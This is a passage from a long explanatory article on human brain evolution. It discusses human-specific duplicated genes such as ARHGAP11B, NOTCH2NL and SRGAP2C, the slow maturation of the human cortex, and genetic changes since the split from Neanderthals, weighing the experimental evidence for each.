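A duplication adds a new gene, unlike the changes near *DACH1* and *CCNB1IP1*, which adjust the activity of existing ones. Because the original gene still works, the copy can change without harm. It may acquire a new role, although many copies stop working. Humans have several working copies that no other ape has. Of these, *ARHGAP11B*, the *NOTCH2NL* genes and *SRGAP2C* have the best evidence for a role in brain development.

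### Why early genomes missed them

Geneticists used to read DNA in short pieces, which a program joined wherever their ends overlapped. Two copies of a gene that duplicated in the last few million years typically differ at fewer than one base in a hundred, so a piece from one copy fits the other almost as well. Programs often merged the copies or put them in the wrong place. The long, nearly identical blocks that cause this problem make up 7 per cent of the human genome, or 218 million bases, according to a review by Soto and colleagues.

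Such errors misled doctors as well as evolutionary biologists. Some people are missing part of a region of chromosome 1 called 1q21.1, and many of them have small heads. Heide and Huttner (2021), in *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly*, explain that the first studies of this condition used a reference genome with the *NOTCH2NL* genes in the wrong position, so the genes seemed to lie outside the missing DNA. A later team used a corrected map to re-examine data from nine patients with small heads, and found that all nine had lost *NOTCH2NLA*, *NOTCH2NLB* or both.

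The first complete human genome, published in 2022, filled in the regions missing from the 2001 draft. *Human-specific gene expansions contribute to brain evolution* (Soto et al., 2025) used this genome to identify 213 gene families that probably include a copy unique to humans. Within these families, 362 genes were active in the brain and present in every modern human genome tested.

### From 213 families to about ten

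Probably not all of the 362 genes are new, because each family includes an original gene that other apes share, and that original would usually pass both tests. In the preprint of the same study, Soto and colleagues narrowed the list to 13 families whose human-only copies are fixed and have convincing patterns of activity in the brain.

The shortlist of 13 families is close to an older one. In *The role of duplicated genes in human brain evolution and disease*, Sekar, Soto and colleagues (2019) started with just over 30 families and selected ten that were likely to be functional today. The complete genome increased the number of candidate families about sevenfold, but the shortlist grew only from ten to 13. The two shortlists used somewhat different criteria, so even this increase may not be real. Counting genes instead of families gives a slightly higher number, because a family can include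 several genes, as *NOTCH2NL* includes three. *Evolution and cell-type specificity of human-specific genes preferentially expressed in progenitors* reports 15 human-specific genes that are especially active in the progenitors of the fetal cortex.

*Influence of cis-regulatory elements on expression divergence in human segmental duplications* (2026) reports that human-specific copies also tend to be less active than the originals. In a reporter assay in nerve-like cells, about a third of the enhancer sequences compared differed in strength between copy and original, but typically by only 13 per cent. The DNA around a copy's new location probably affects its activity more than changes within the copied enhancers do.

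Yoo and colleagues estimate that each ape lineage, including humans, has hundreds of its own new duplications that contain possible genes. They argue that this challenges the view, going back to King and Wilson, that apes differ mainly because of subtle changes in regulatory DNA. Duplications deserve more attention than they got when nobody could sequence them. But since chimpanzees have hundreds too, the number of duplications cannot explain human cognition any more than the number of HARs can.

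To look for duplicated genes that affect the brain, Soto's team disabled the zebrafish counterparts of nine such genes and, in other larvae, supplied RNA from the human copies. *GPR89B* increased brain size, though only slightly according to UC Davis Genome Center's *Finding Human Brain Genes in Duplicated DNA*, and *FRMPD2B* altered signalling at synapses. Zebrafish have no layered cortex, so these results can identify genes worth testing in mammals but can't show what either gene does in a human brain.

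### ARHGAP11B

*ARHGAP11A*, the original gene, has 12 exons, the segments kept in the finished RNA. A duplication about five million years ago copied the first eight. Heide and Huttner describe an experiment in which a reconstruction of this early copy did not make progenitors multiply.

The gene's present function depends on a later mutation that changed a single C to a G. The G creates a new site where the cell cuts the RNA, so the cell removes 55 more bases than before. As in *MYH16*, the loss shifts the reading of every later triplet. The protein loses the end of the region responsible for the parent protein's chemical activity and gains a new tail of 47 amino acids.

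The parent protein is mainly in the nucleus, but the shortened protein, ARHGAP11B, enters the mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy. There it helps keep a pore closed, which raises the calcium level inside the mitochondria. The cell then breaks down more of the amino acid glutamine, as many cancer cells do. The gene makes progenitors multiply only if they can break down this extra glutamine.

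Adding *ARHGAP11B* to embryonic mice increased the number of basal progenitors. These are the dividing cells that have left the inner surface of the cortical wall, including outer radial glia. About half of the mice developed cortical folds. *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex* (Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues, 2018) reported that ferrets given the gene had more outer radial glia, a longer period of neurogenesis and more upper-layer neurons. The most realistic animal test used marmosets, with the gene controlled by its own human regulatory DNA. The marmoset fetuses had a larger, folded cortex with more upper-layer neurons, but an experiment on fetuses cannot show whether the gene affects behaviour.

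Fischer, Fernández Ortuño and colleagues (2022), in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B ensures human-like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids*, added the gene to chimpanzee organoids. Two days later, basal progenitors had doubled as a share of the treated cells and their descendants, a rise of about 10 percentage points. When the researchers blocked the ARHGAP11B protein in human organoids with a fragment of the protein made by its parent gene, ARHGAP11A, the number of dividing basal progenitors fell to the chimpanzee level. The same fragment had no effect in chimpanzee organoids, which lack ARHGAP11B.

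Deleting *ARHGAP11B* was harder, because the available gene-editing tools could not distinguish it from its parent gene, *ARHGAP11A*. Fischer and colleagues removed both genes from two human cell lines and then restored one or the other. Organoids with only *ARHGAP11A* restored had fewer outer radial glia than those with *ARHGAP11B* restored.

These experiments are strong evidence that human progenitors need *ARHGAP11B*, but weaker evidence that it accounts for the whole difference from chimpanzees. The match with the "chimpanzee level" comes from one human and one chimpanzee cell line, and lines from the same species can differ. Fischer and colleagues also measured the proportions of cells, not how many neurons were produced in total. The treated chimpanzee organoids produced a larger share of upper-layer neurons, probably at the expense of deep-layer ones. Doubling the basal progenitors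 in a dish for a few days therefore doesn't show that a brain would have twice as many neurons.

### NOTCH2NL and its neighbour NBPF14

*NOTCH2* encodes a receptor that helps keep stem cells from turning into neurons. An ape ancestor acquired a partial copy of it, which chimpanzees and gorillas still have in nonfunctional form. On the human line, a repair process replaced part of the broken copy with sequence from the intact *NOTCH2*, which made it work again. Further duplications then produced *NOTCH2NLB*, *NOTCH2NLA* and *NOTCH2NLC*, in that order.

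A cell's Notch receptors respond to Delta, a protein on neighbouring cells, but Delta on the same cell can interfere with them. NOTCH2NLB binds to the cell's own Delta and leaves less of it at the surface. This strengthens Notch signalling, so the cell divides again instead of becoming a neuron.

In human progenitors grown from stem cells, extra *NOTCH2NLB* led each cell to produce more descendants and eventually more neurons. Another team deleted *NOTCH2NLA*, *NOTCH2NLB* and one of the two copies of *NOTCH2NLC*, which made human organoids smaller and genes involved in forming neurons more active. These results agree, but the deletion experiment used only one edited cell line, and adding *NOTCH2NL* to mouse organoids had no obvious effect on their growth.

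Founder cells that only copy themselves do not produce basal progenitors, the source of most cortical neurons. Eşiyok, Liutikaite and colleagues (2025), in *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance*, tested whether *NBPF14*, a human-specific gene next to *NOTCH2NLB*, leads founders to produce these progenitors. They injected RNA from one or both genes into single stem cells in slices of embryonic mouse cortex, and repeated the comparison in chimpanzee organoids.

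*NBPF14* made more cells leave the inner surface. After 24 hours, 43 per cent of the descendants of treated mouse cells still touched it, compared with 66 per cent in controls. After 48 hours, the figures were 13 and 29 per cent. The gene seems to act by tilting the plane in which a stem cell divides, so that one daughter loses its attachment. In a very small sample from chimpanzee organoids, 6 of 11 dividing cells with *NBPF14* had an oblique plane, compared with none of 9 controls.

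| Added gene | Founder cells | Basal progenitors |
|---|---|---|
| *NOTCH2NLB* | more in chimpanzee organoids, no clear change in mice | no clear change |
| *NBPF14* | fewer in mice | more |
| Both | no clear change | more |

Eşiyok and colleagues infer that either gene alone would eventually have produced a smaller cortex, because *NBPF14* would have used up the founder cells and *NOTCH2NLB* would have kept too many of them from differentiating. This remains a prediction, since their experiments lasted at most eight days and did not count the final number of neurons. It is consistent with the earlier result that *NOTCH2NLB* alone increases neuron output in human cells, which already have *NBPF14*. In chimpanzee organoids, *NBPF14* alone nearly doubled the share of outer radial glia among treated cells outside the founder layer, but adding both genes left that share unchanged.

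If the prediction is right, the changes are harder to count. The *NOTCH2NL* genes evolved in pairs with *NBPF* genes, so a single duplication could have added two genes that help only together.

### SRGAP2C

The third case affects the connections between neurons. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex sit on spines, small knobs on a neuron's dendrites. The original gene, *SRGAP2A*, helps spines mature and limits how many form. According to *Complex intrachromosomal rearrangement in 1q leading to 1q32.2 microdeletion*, a duplication about 3.4 million years ago copied the first nine of the gene's 22 exons and created *SRGAP2B*. Later duplications of *SRGAP2B* created *SRGAP2C* about 2.4 million years ago and *SRGAP2D* about a million years ago.

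SRGAP2A proteins work in pairs. SRGAP2C, which derives from SRGAP2A, lacks the last 49 amino acids of the region where they join, but it can still bind to SRGAP2A. The mismatched pair is unstable, and the cell destroys it. A neuron with SRGAP2C therefore behaves as if it had less SRGAP2A, growing more spines that take longer to mature.

*SRGAP2C* gained its full effect only through changes that came after the duplication 2.4 million years ago. Its protein lost five arginine amino acids that SRGAP2B still has. *The human-specific paralogs SRGAP2B and SRGAP2C differentially modulate SRGAP2A-dependent synaptic development* compared the two in mouse neurons and found that only SRGAP2C kept spine density high into adulthood. People also vary more in how many copies of *SRGAP2B* they have, which suggests that its exact dose matters less.

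The best evidence from human cells comes from cortical neurons transplanted into mice, where they still develop at their slow human pace. In 2024, a team that included Vanderhaeghen and Polleux reduced the activity of *SRGAP2B* and *SRGAP2C* in such neurons, and their synapses matured much faster. This shows that the slow pace depends on these gene copies, although other genes also contribute to it.

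*Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys* reports that monkeys with an added *SRGAP2C* gene had slower brain development and later synaptic maturation, and did better on tasks that required planning movements.

### The dates and the fossils

The table lists the estimated dates beside the average braincase volumes that Tattersall and colleagues give for fossils of about the same age. The date for *NOTCH2NL* comes from David Haussler's group in California.

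| Change | Estimated date (million years ago) | Brains at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| *ARHGAP11B* duplication | 5 | probably close to a chimpanzee's |
| *NOTCH2NL* repair | 3 to 4 | 446 ml (*Australopithecus afarensis*) |
| *SRGAP2B* duplication | 3.4 | 446 ml (*Australopithecus afarensis*) |
| *SRGAP2C* duplication | 2.4 | early *Homo*, growth beginning |
| *SRGAP2D* duplication | 1 | 959 ml (*Homo erectus*) |

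*ARHGAP11B* appeared long before brains grew much. Either the C-to-G change came much later than the duplication, or the gene with that change had little effect on brain size until other changes occurred. Nobody has dated the C-to-G change well enough to tell which.

*SRGAP2C* fits the fossils better, since it appeared around the time of the earliest *Homo*. But a match in time is weak evidence when so many duplications could have matched. The 2026 enhancer study examined 26 families with well-established human-specific copies. If each family had only one duplication, and these were spread evenly over six million years, about two would fall in any half-million-year period by chance. The dates are also uncertain, because geneticists estimate them from the differences between copies, and the kind of repair that revived *NOTCH2NL* erases such differences and makes copies look younger.

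Neanderthals and Denisovans had *ARHGAP11B*, as *The Gliocentric Brain* notes, and Neanderthals also had *SRGAP2C*. Both groups also had *NOTCH2NL* genes, including some variants that researchers have not found in living people. So none of these duplications can explain a mental ability that modern humans had and Neanderthals lacked, if there was one.

### Could one of these genes be the key change?

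Many of the experiments added a gene under regulatory DNA that makes it far more active than it is in a human fetus, so the effects may not occur at natural levels of activity. This is a particular concern for duplicated genes, whose natural activity tends to be low. The concern is much weaker for *ARHGAP11B*, because the marmosets had the gene's own regulatory DNA, and Fischer and colleagues found that extra ARHGAP11B in ordinary human organoids did not significantly increase their outer radial glia. It remains unresolved for *NBPF14*, which nobody has yet managed to remove selectively from human cells.

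People who lack some of these genes provide another test. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that 72 per cent of people with a 1q21.1 deletion have small heads, and 42 per cent of people with an extra copy of the region have large heads. The 72 per cent figure may be too high for carriers in general, since doctors are more likely to test people with symptoms. According to *Keeping the balance*, about 0.027 per cent (one in 3,700) of the volunteers in UK Biobank, a large health study of British adults, have the deletion. These carriers were well enough to enrol in middle age.

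People with this deletion provide only limited evidence about the *NOTCH2NL* genes. They normally have an intact region on their other copy of chromosome 1, so they have lost half the dose. The deletion also removes other genes that might affect head size, including *NBPF14* and usually *GPR89B*. The human evidence for *ARHGAP11B* is even weaker. Some people are missing a nearby region from both copies of chromosome 15, but Heide and Huttner found that these people had probably kept at least one working copy of *ARHGAP11B*. They regard the gene's role in small heads as an open question.

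People with an extra copy of the 1q21.1 distal region have a larger cortical surface on average, but they do worse than average on cognitive tests. *1q21.1 distal copy number variants are associated with cerebral and cognitive alterations* compared brain scans from 28 people with a deletion of the region, 22 with a duplication and about 37,000 others. People with the deletion had a smaller cortical surface and also did worse than average on the tests. *Evolution of Human Brain Size-Associated NOTCH2NL Genes Proceeds toward Reduced Protein Levels* argues that modern humans may have evolved to make less NOTCH2NL protein. If so, more of the protein is useful only up to a point, and a larger cortex is not always an advantage.

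*TBC1D3*, another duplicated gene family, increases progenitor growth in experiments, and Yoo and colleagues list it among the human duplications linked to a larger frontal cortex. People can differ by as many as 20 copies, according to *Independent expansion, selection, and hypervariability of the TBC1D3 gene family in humans*, so the exact number seems unlikely to be essential. Only some of the copies are active, which may be why the variation does so little harm.

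The animal experiments also provide little evidence about the mental abilities that separate humans from chimpanzees. Fischer and colleagues cite a mouse line in which *ARHGAP11B*, expressed at roughly natural levels, enlarged the cortex into adulthood and improved cognitive performance on laboratory tests. That is better evidence than a larger fetal cortex, but neither these mice nor the monkeys with *SRGAP2C* gained anything like language or cumulative culture.

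The three best cases also act on different parts of development. *NOTCH2NLB* maintains the founder cells, *ARHGAP11B* multiplies the progenitors that come from them, and *SRGAP2C* changes how finished neurons connect. Removing any one of these genes from human tissue moves the tissue away from the normal human pattern, as we would expect if human brain development depends on all three. No experiment has yet put all three into chimpanzee tissue to measure how much of the difference between the species they produce together.

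## Slow maturation of the human cortex, from the 1977 hypothesis to 2026

*SRGAP2C* makes synapses mature more slowly. Long before biologists knew of the gene, they suspected that slow development had shaped the human mind. If so, a few changes in timing could have had wide-ranging effects.

### Gould's hypothesis and the three claims inside it

In the 1920s, the Dutch anatomist Louis Bolk argued that adult humans resemble young apes in having small jaws and flat faces. He concluded that human development as a whole had slowed. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould revived the idea in 1977. He thought a general slowing of development had been central to human evolution, but did not insist that every human trait was juvenile. Biologists call this slowing neoteny when it makes juvenile features last longer than they did in an ancestor.

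The hypothesis combines three claims: humans develop more slowly, they develop for longer, and adults keep a juvenile form. Any of these can be true without the others. Suppose an ancestor's organ matures by 10 per cent a year and is complete at age ten. If the descendant's organ matures by 5 per cent a year and stops at ten, the adult keeps a half-mature organ, like that of a five-year-old ancestor. If it continues at that rate to age 20, it matures fully, but ten years later than the ancestor's. If it develops at the ancestral rate until age 20, it goes beyond the ancestral adult form.

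Somel, Franz and colleagues (2009), in *Transcriptional neoteny in the human brain*, attribute the size of the human brain to rapid growth soon after birth, not to a longer period of growth. The case for neoteny in the brain therefore depends on how quickly its cells mature rather than on its size.

### Gene activity

Somel's team measured gene activity in the prefrontal cortex of 39 humans, 14 chimpanzees and 9 rhesus macaques of different ages. For each gene, they tested whether the human and chimpanzee curves of activity against age matched better after a shift in age. They used the macaques to work out whether the human or the chimpanzee lineage had changed.

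They could classify 299 genes this way. Activity had become delayed on the human line in 38 per cent of them. Human acceleration, chimpanzee delay and chimpanzee acceleration each accounted for 15 to 25 per cent, so 28 to 40 per cent of the genes whose timing changed in humans sped up. A second set of samples, from nine individuals per species, again showed an excess of human delays.

A mixture of delays and accelerations does not rule out slower maturation overall. When the team first tried the method on two regions of the human brain, the prefrontal cortex and the earlier-maturing caudate nucleus, only 58 per cent of the shifted genes showed the expected delay in the prefrontal cortex. The mixture does count against Bolk's uniform slowdown. The delayed genes made up about 4 per cent of those tested. Simulations showed that the method misses many shifts, but Somel and colleagues could still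 exclude a delay affecting every gene.

A later comparison of humans and macaques, *Evolution and transition of expression trajectory during human brain development*, also found both kinds of change, and delays were more common in all five brain regions studied. Because it did not include chimpanzees, it cannot show whether the delays arose before or after the human and chimpanzee lines split.

In *Extension of cortical synaptic development distinguishes humans from chimpanzees and macaques*, Liu, Somel and colleagues (2012) compared prefrontal samples from 23 humans, 12 chimpanzees and 26 macaques. They found 702 genes whose activity changed with age in a way unique to humans, and 55 with a pattern unique to chimpanzees. The activity of one group of 184 genes, many of them involved in synapses, peaked at about five years of age in humans but within the first year in chimpanzees and macaques.

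### Synapses and myelin

Petanjek, Judaš and colleagues (2011), in *Extraordinary neoteny of synaptic spines in the human prefrontal cortex*, counted the spines on neurons from people who had died at ages from newborn to 91. Spine density in childhood was two to three times the adult level. It began to fall around puberty and kept falling until about age 30. The main study behind the earlier view that pruning ends in adolescence had included only one brain between the ages of 15 and 32.

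Those spine counts cover only humans, but Liu's team used an electron microscope to count synapses in 12 humans, six chimpanzees and nine macaques. Human synapse density peaked at about four years of age. The chimpanzee counts were reliable only for the first year of life, when density rose as steeply as in macaques.

A larger chimpanzee sample contradicts the idea that the late peak is uniquely human. In *Synaptogenesis and Development of Pyramidal Neuron Dendritic Morphology in the Chimpanzee Neocortex* (2014), Bianchi, Stimpson and colleagues stained a synaptic protein in the brains of 18 chimpanzees aged from birth to 41. Synapse density peaked at three to five years, close to the human age and far later than the macaque's three months. The dendrites of prefrontal neurons also matured later than those in sensory and motor areas, as they do in humans.

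Bianchi and colleagues point out that Liu's gene study had only three chimpanzee brains between the age of one and adulthood. Bianchi's prefrontal curve narrowly missed statistical significance, so the exact age at which synapses peak is uncertain. Still, Bianchi's team counted synapses in chimpanzees of the relevant ages, whereas Liu's team mostly inferred them from gene and protein activity. A long build-up of synapses probably evolved before the human and chimpanzee lineages separated.

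The evidence for a human delay is better for myelin. In *Prolonged myelination in human neocortical evolution*, Miller, Duka and colleagues (2012) measured the density of myelinated axons in 24 humans and 20 chimpanzees. Human infants had less than 2 per cent of the adult density, compared with about 20 per cent in chimpanzee infants. By adolescence, humans had reached about 60 per cent and chimpanzees 96 per cent. Human myelin continued to increase until the end of the third decade. The team used different stains for the two species, but the stains gave similar results on the same chimpanzee tissue.

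### How much delay is left after scaling

Humans reach almost every stage of life later than chimpanzees. They get their last teeth, have children and die at older ages, so a late-maturing cortex may simply be part of a longer life. Female chimpanzees reach sexual maturity at eight or nine and girls at 13 or 14, a ratio of about 1.6. The table multiplies the chimpanzee ages by this ratio.

| Milestone | Chimpanzee age (years) | Chimpanzee age × 1.6 | Observed human age |
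|---|---|---|---|
| Synapse density peaks | 3 to 5 | 5 to 8 | about 4 to 5 |
| Synapses or spines fall to about the adult level | about 10 | about 16 | about 30 |
| Myelin density is close to the adult level | 9 to 11 | 14 to 18 | 28 or later |

After adjusting for humans' longer lifespan, synapse density peaks no later in humans than in chimpanzees, and the gap in pruning shrinks from 20 years to 14. Even 14 years may be too large, because the two studies measured different things. Bianchi's team also grouped all chimpanzees older than 11 as adults, so a slow decline in early adulthood would have been hard to see. The myelin delay is the most robust to the adjustment. It would disappear only if human lifetimes were at least 2.5 times as long as chimpanzee lifetimes.

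Liu and colleagues made a more thorough correction by aligning the activity curves of 8,613 genes. The average delay closely matched the differences in life history and brain growth between the species. Three of their five groups of genes with human-specific patterns, including the synaptic group, showed a significantly longer delay, with no equivalent in the cerebellum. This suggests a general slowdown with extra delays in the prefrontal cortex, although the one in synaptic genes depends on the small chimpanzee sample that Bianchi's team criticized.

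Myelin density is better evidence of immaturity at birth than the percentage of adult brain size a newborn has reached, because it does not depend directly on how large the brain will become. Miller's team cites figures of 27 per cent for a human newborn and 36 per cent for a chimpanzee. With the average adult braincases given earlier, those percentages correspond to about 360 and 146 millilitres. The human newborn's brain is therefore already about two and a half times as large as the chimpanzee's, and its percentage is lower only because the adult human brain is so big. White matter (the tissue made up mostly of axons) also gains volume faster in humans than in chimpanzees during the first year.

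### Timers inside neurons

Human neurons mature slowly even in a dish or a mouse brain, so part of the timing must come from the cells themselves. In *Mitochondria metabolism sets the species-specific tempo of neuronal development* (2023), Iwata, Casimir and colleagues linked this timing to mitochondria. They labelled cortical neurons as the cells formed, to compare human and mouse neurons of the same age. Mitochondria took three to four weeks to mature in mouse neurons and several months in human ones. About two weeks after the neurons formed, the maximum rate at which mouse mitochondria used oxygen was more than ten times the human rate.

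The team then used drugs or genetic changes to make mitochondria in human neurons more active. The neurons matured weeks early, with more complex branches, greater electrical excitability and working synapses. In mouse neurons, raising mitochondrial activity also sped up maturation, and lowering it slowed maturation down. Because altering mitochondrial activity changed the pace in both directions, it must help control that pace and is not merely a sign of maturity.

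Another timer for neuronal maturation starts in progenitors, the cells that produce neurons. DNA is wound around proteins, and this packaging, called chromatin, affects which genes a cell can use. Ciceri, Baggiolini and colleagues (2024) found in *An epigenetic barrier sets the timing of human neuronal maturation* that enzymes including EZH2, EHMT1, EHMT2 and DOT1L help set up a chromatin barrier in progenitors. Neurons inherit this barrier, which holds back their maturation programme, and lose it only slowly.

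The team briefly blocked the enzymes in progenitor cells, and the neurons those cells produced acquired mature properties quickly. Disabling several of the barrier's components in the neurons themselves also made them mature early. The progenitor result is more striking because the effect outlasted the drug and carried over into a different type of cell.

These experiments show what can change how fast a human neuron matures, but not which DNA changes slowed it during evolution. Iwata's team compared humans with mice, so much of the difference could have evolved before the human and chimpanzee lines split, as the late synapse peak probably did. A drug can also speed up maturation by acting on a step that didn't change during evolution.

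### Does slowness help a brain learn?

Petanjek's team explains the possible benefit with the selective stabilization hypothesis. A young brain makes more synapses than it keeps, and activity determines which survive. If the process lasts longer, more of the final wiring can reflect what a child has seen, heard and practised. The surplus was larger on upper-layer neurons, the last to form, than on deep-layer neurons that send signals out of the cortex.

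Chimpanzees provide some support for a link between slow maturation and learning. According to Bianchi's team, young chimpanzees need at least five years to master tool use, which they learn from their mothers while their synapse density rises and peaks. But if chimpanzees have a synapse peak similar to that of humans and still acquire no language, a long build-up of synapses cannot be enough for a human mind.

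A direct test would change only the pace of development and then measure learning. Nobody has done this in a primate, and Iwata and colleagues list the effect of slow maturation on brain function as a question their methods might help answer. The closest experiment is the one on monkeys with added *SRGAP2C*, but that gene also increases the number of spines, so the monkeys' improved planning may not be due to slow development.

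Slow maturation could also be a by-product. Miller and colleagues call the evolutionary significance of late myelination uncertain. They suggest that selection may have favoured longer learning after puberty, or that myelination finishes late because childhood growth slowed. They lacked comparable data on how chimpanzees' mental abilities change after puberty, which would help decide between these explanations.

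### One timer or many

If a single master timer controlled the whole cortex, one mutation could have delayed thousands of events. The mitochondrial and chromatin experiments make this plausible, because changing one process accelerated several features of a neuron together. Liu's team also proposed the transcription factor MEF2A as a possible master switch for synapses. It appears to control some of the 184 genes in the delayed synaptic group, including other regulators, so delaying all 184 need not have required 184 mutations. The evidence for MEF2A comes mainly from matching activity patterns and known target genes. No experiment has reset the human schedule by changing MEF2A.

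A single timer does not explain why some genes sped up, or why the prefrontal cortex has delays that the cerebellum lacks. The myelin results are also hard to attribute to a known timer, because Miller's team measured two proteins that regulate myelin and neither changed with age in a way that matched the long human delay.

Research on other tissues also suggests that the pace of development has several causes. PRBB's *The rhythm of life* describes work by Miki Ebisuya's team on the segmentation clock, the repeating cycle of gene activity that divides the early embryo into segments that later form the spine. The team blocked different metabolic processes in human and mouse cells and concluded that no single principle, including metabolism, sets that pace. In a review of the work on neurons, Casimir, a co-author of the mitochondrial study, also describes mitochondria as acting alongside other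 mechanisms, some general and some specific to particular genes.

The evidence best fits a general slowdown that came with a longer life, plus separate delays in certain cells and regions. This suggests more than one genetic change, but far fewer changes than there are delayed genes. The dates of those changes are unknown. Liu's team found a possible trace of recent selection near *MEF2A* and suggested that the synaptic delay arose after the split from Neanderthals, but in 2026 Song and colleagues still listed the timing of neuronal maturation and myelination in archaic humans as unknown.

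## What changed after the split from Neanderthals, 2010 to 2026

Since 2010, geneticists have been able to read much of the Neanderthal genome, which helps them work out when human-specific changes arose. Changes that we share with Neanderthals probably arose before the two lines separated, and those found only in modern humans are probably younger. The younger changes cannot explain why Neanderthals had brains as large as ours, but they might explain something that modern humans could do and Neanderthals could not.

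Zeberg, Jakobsson and Pääbo (2024), in *The genetic changes that shaped Neandertals, Denisovans, and modern humans*, put the split between modern humans and Neanderthals at about 600,000 years ago. A 2026 paper, *Hypothesis: A modern human range expansion ~300,000 years ago explains Neanderthal origins*, cites an older range, 694,000 to 825,000 years ago. By these estimates, modern humans have been separate from Neanderthals for only the last 10 to 14 per cent of the time since the split from chimpanzees. Neanderthals lived in western Eurasia, and their relatives, the Denisovans, lived farther east. Both had disappeared by about 40,000 years ago.

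Few archaic genomes are good enough for a base-by-base comparison. In *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure*, Massilani, Peyrégne and colleagues (2026) had five from Neanderthals and two from Denisovans, and earlier studies had fewer. So a change that looks exclusive to modern humans could still be found in the next Neanderthal genome to be sequenced.

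### Counting the late changes

In *The cis-regulatory effects of modern human-specific variants*, Weiss, Harshman and colleagues (2021) listed single-base changes that no archaic human or ape in their samples had. They excluded positions where two large databases showed variation among living people. This left 14,042 changes, about one in a thousand of the 14 million on the human line.

The number is small because most of the mutations each genome copy has gained since the split still vary among living people. At 25 new mutations per generation, each copy gained about 600,000 in 600,000 years. Some variation is older than the split, as with human and chimpanzee DNA, so in much of the genome one person's copy is closer to a Neanderthal's than to another living person's. A change can be universal in modern humans and absent from archaic ones only where all living people's copies are more closely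 related to one another than to any archaic copy.

In *An ancestral recombination graph of human, Neanderthal, and Denisovan genomes*, Schaefer, Shapiro and Green (2021) estimated how much of the genome meets this condition by reconstructing family trees for successive stretches of DNA from 279 living people, two Neanderthals and a Denisovan. In about 7 per cent of the genome, none of the living people's copies grouped with an archaic one. Only 1.5 per cent of the genome met this test and also had a change that practically all the living people shared. Even in those regions, most individual bases are the same in Neanderthals. The true shares may be lower, because the method overestimated them in simulations.

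The list of protein changes is much shorter. Zeberg and colleagues consulted a catalogue containing 113 changes that researchers had considered nearly fixed. When Zeberg's team checked 25 Khoe-San people from southern Africa and 25 Ayta people from the Philippines, they found the ancestral version for 42 of those changes. Some ancestral versions had survived in Africa since before the Neanderthal split, and others had returned through interbreeding. The original list had looked more complete than it was because most sequenced genomes came from people of European descent.

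Zeberg and colleagues expect very few changes, if any, to separate every modern human from every Neanderthal and Denisovan. They suggest defining modern humans by a combination of changes, with each person having most but not necessarily all of them. Suppose there were 100 such changes, each independently present on 99 per cent of genome copies. The average copy would have 99 of them, but only 37 per cent of copies would have all 100. The combination could matter a great deal even if no single change in it were essential.

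### Interbreeding as a natural experiment

About 2 per cent of the DNA of people with ancestry outside Africa comes from Neanderthals, and some populations in Oceania have more than 5 per cent from Denisovans. *On the antiquity of language* recounts that the first Neanderthal DNA to be sequenced, from the small separate genome in mitochondria, seemed to show that Neanderthals had left no descendants among living people. The full Neanderthal genome overturned that view.

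Length helps to distinguish DNA gained through interbreeding from stretches that both lines inherited from their common ancestor. Matching chromosomes exchange pieces each generation, so an inherited stretch gets shorter over time. If exchanges occur at a rate *r* per base per generation, the expected length after *N* generations is 1/(*rN*). With *r* at one in 100 million and 2,000 generations since the interbreeding, the expected length is 50,000 bases. Stretches from the common ancestor have had far longer to break up, and fewer than 5 per cent should exceed 12,000 bases.

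Because modern humans interbred with Neanderthals, researchers can study archaic versions of genes in living people. Most people have a modern version of the enzyme glutathione reductase, but 0.06 per cent of UK Biobank volunteers have the ancestral version, inherited from Neanderthals. These carriers have a higher risk of inflammatory bowel disease and of atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits in arteries. Researchers can't make this kind of comparison for a change that everyone alive today has.

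Modern humans inherited some Neanderthal DNA, but selection may have removed variants that acted in the brain. Zeberg and colleagues cite an analysis of 405 traits in which Neanderthal DNA had the least influence on cognitive ones, and another that found it affects gene activity less often in the brain than in other organs. The removal of these variants would not show that they made Neanderthals less intelligent, because small populations accumulate mildly harmful variants of every kind. Massilani and colleagues found that long stretches identical on both chromosomes, a sign of related parents, made up 14 to 24 per cent of each of four Neanderthal genomes, compared with 1 to 6 per cent in early modern humans.

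Some large regions of the genome have almost no Neanderthal or Denisovan DNA in anyone, including the one around *FOXP2*. Many geneticists thought selection had removed the archaic versions from these "deserts" because the modern ones mattered so much. *Recovering signatures of archaic hominin introgression using ancestral recombination graphs* (Zhang, Biddanda and colleagues, 2026) weakens that interpretation. Its method, TRACE, detects archaic ancestry from the family trees of living people's DNA, so it can find contributions from groups that nobody has sequenced. It found DNA from an unknown "ghost" population, including inside the deserts. According to Scientific American, this population split from our line more than 500,000 years ago and contributed about 0.5 to 1 per cent of living people's genomes.

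If DNA from one archaic group could persist in a desert, that region cannot have excluded all archaic DNA. Popular Archaeology's *“TRACEing” archaic hominin ancestry in modern humans without archaic genomes* suggests that selection there acted specifically against Neanderthal and Denisovan versions. That could happen if those versions were harmful, even if the modern ones were neither new nor especially valuable. *Comparing Neanderthal introgression maps reveals core agreement but substantial heterogeneity* found that different methods produce substantially different maps of Neanderthal DNA, so the boundaries of the deserts are also uncertain.

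Neanderthals also received about 5 per cent of their ancestry from relatives of modern humans, through interbreeding 200,000 to 300,000 years ago. Some late Neanderthals therefore carried changes that had arisen on the modern human line.

### Testing all 14,042 changes

Most of the late changes lie outside genes, and archaic bones contain no RNA for measuring gene activity. Weiss and colleagues instead tested every change on their list with a massively parallel reporter assay. For each change, they made two 200-base pieces of DNA, one with the modern version at the centre and one with the archaic version. They put the pieces into human embryonic stem cells, neural progenitors and fetal bone-forming cells.

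| Cell type | Active pairs | Active pairs whose versions differed |
|---|---|---|
| Embryonic stem cells | 1,183 | 110 |
| Neural progenitors | 602 | 153 |
| Bone-forming cells | 814 | 243 |
| Any of the three | 1,791 | 407 |

Of the pairs, 13 per cent were active in at least one cell type, and 3 per cent showed a difference between the modern and archaic versions. Most differences were small, with a median of 1.2-fold and only five above twofold. In neural progenitors, the modern version was stronger about as often as it was weaker. The sequences that differed tended to lie near genes that affect the brain and the vocal tract.

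The journal's reviewers asked Weiss and colleagues to be clearer about the method's limits, which are the same as in the HAR screens, and about their use of only three cell types. The 153 differences in neural progenitors are therefore a rough guide to how many late changes affect early brain development, and the total for the whole body could exceed 407.

### TKTL1 and the frontal lobe

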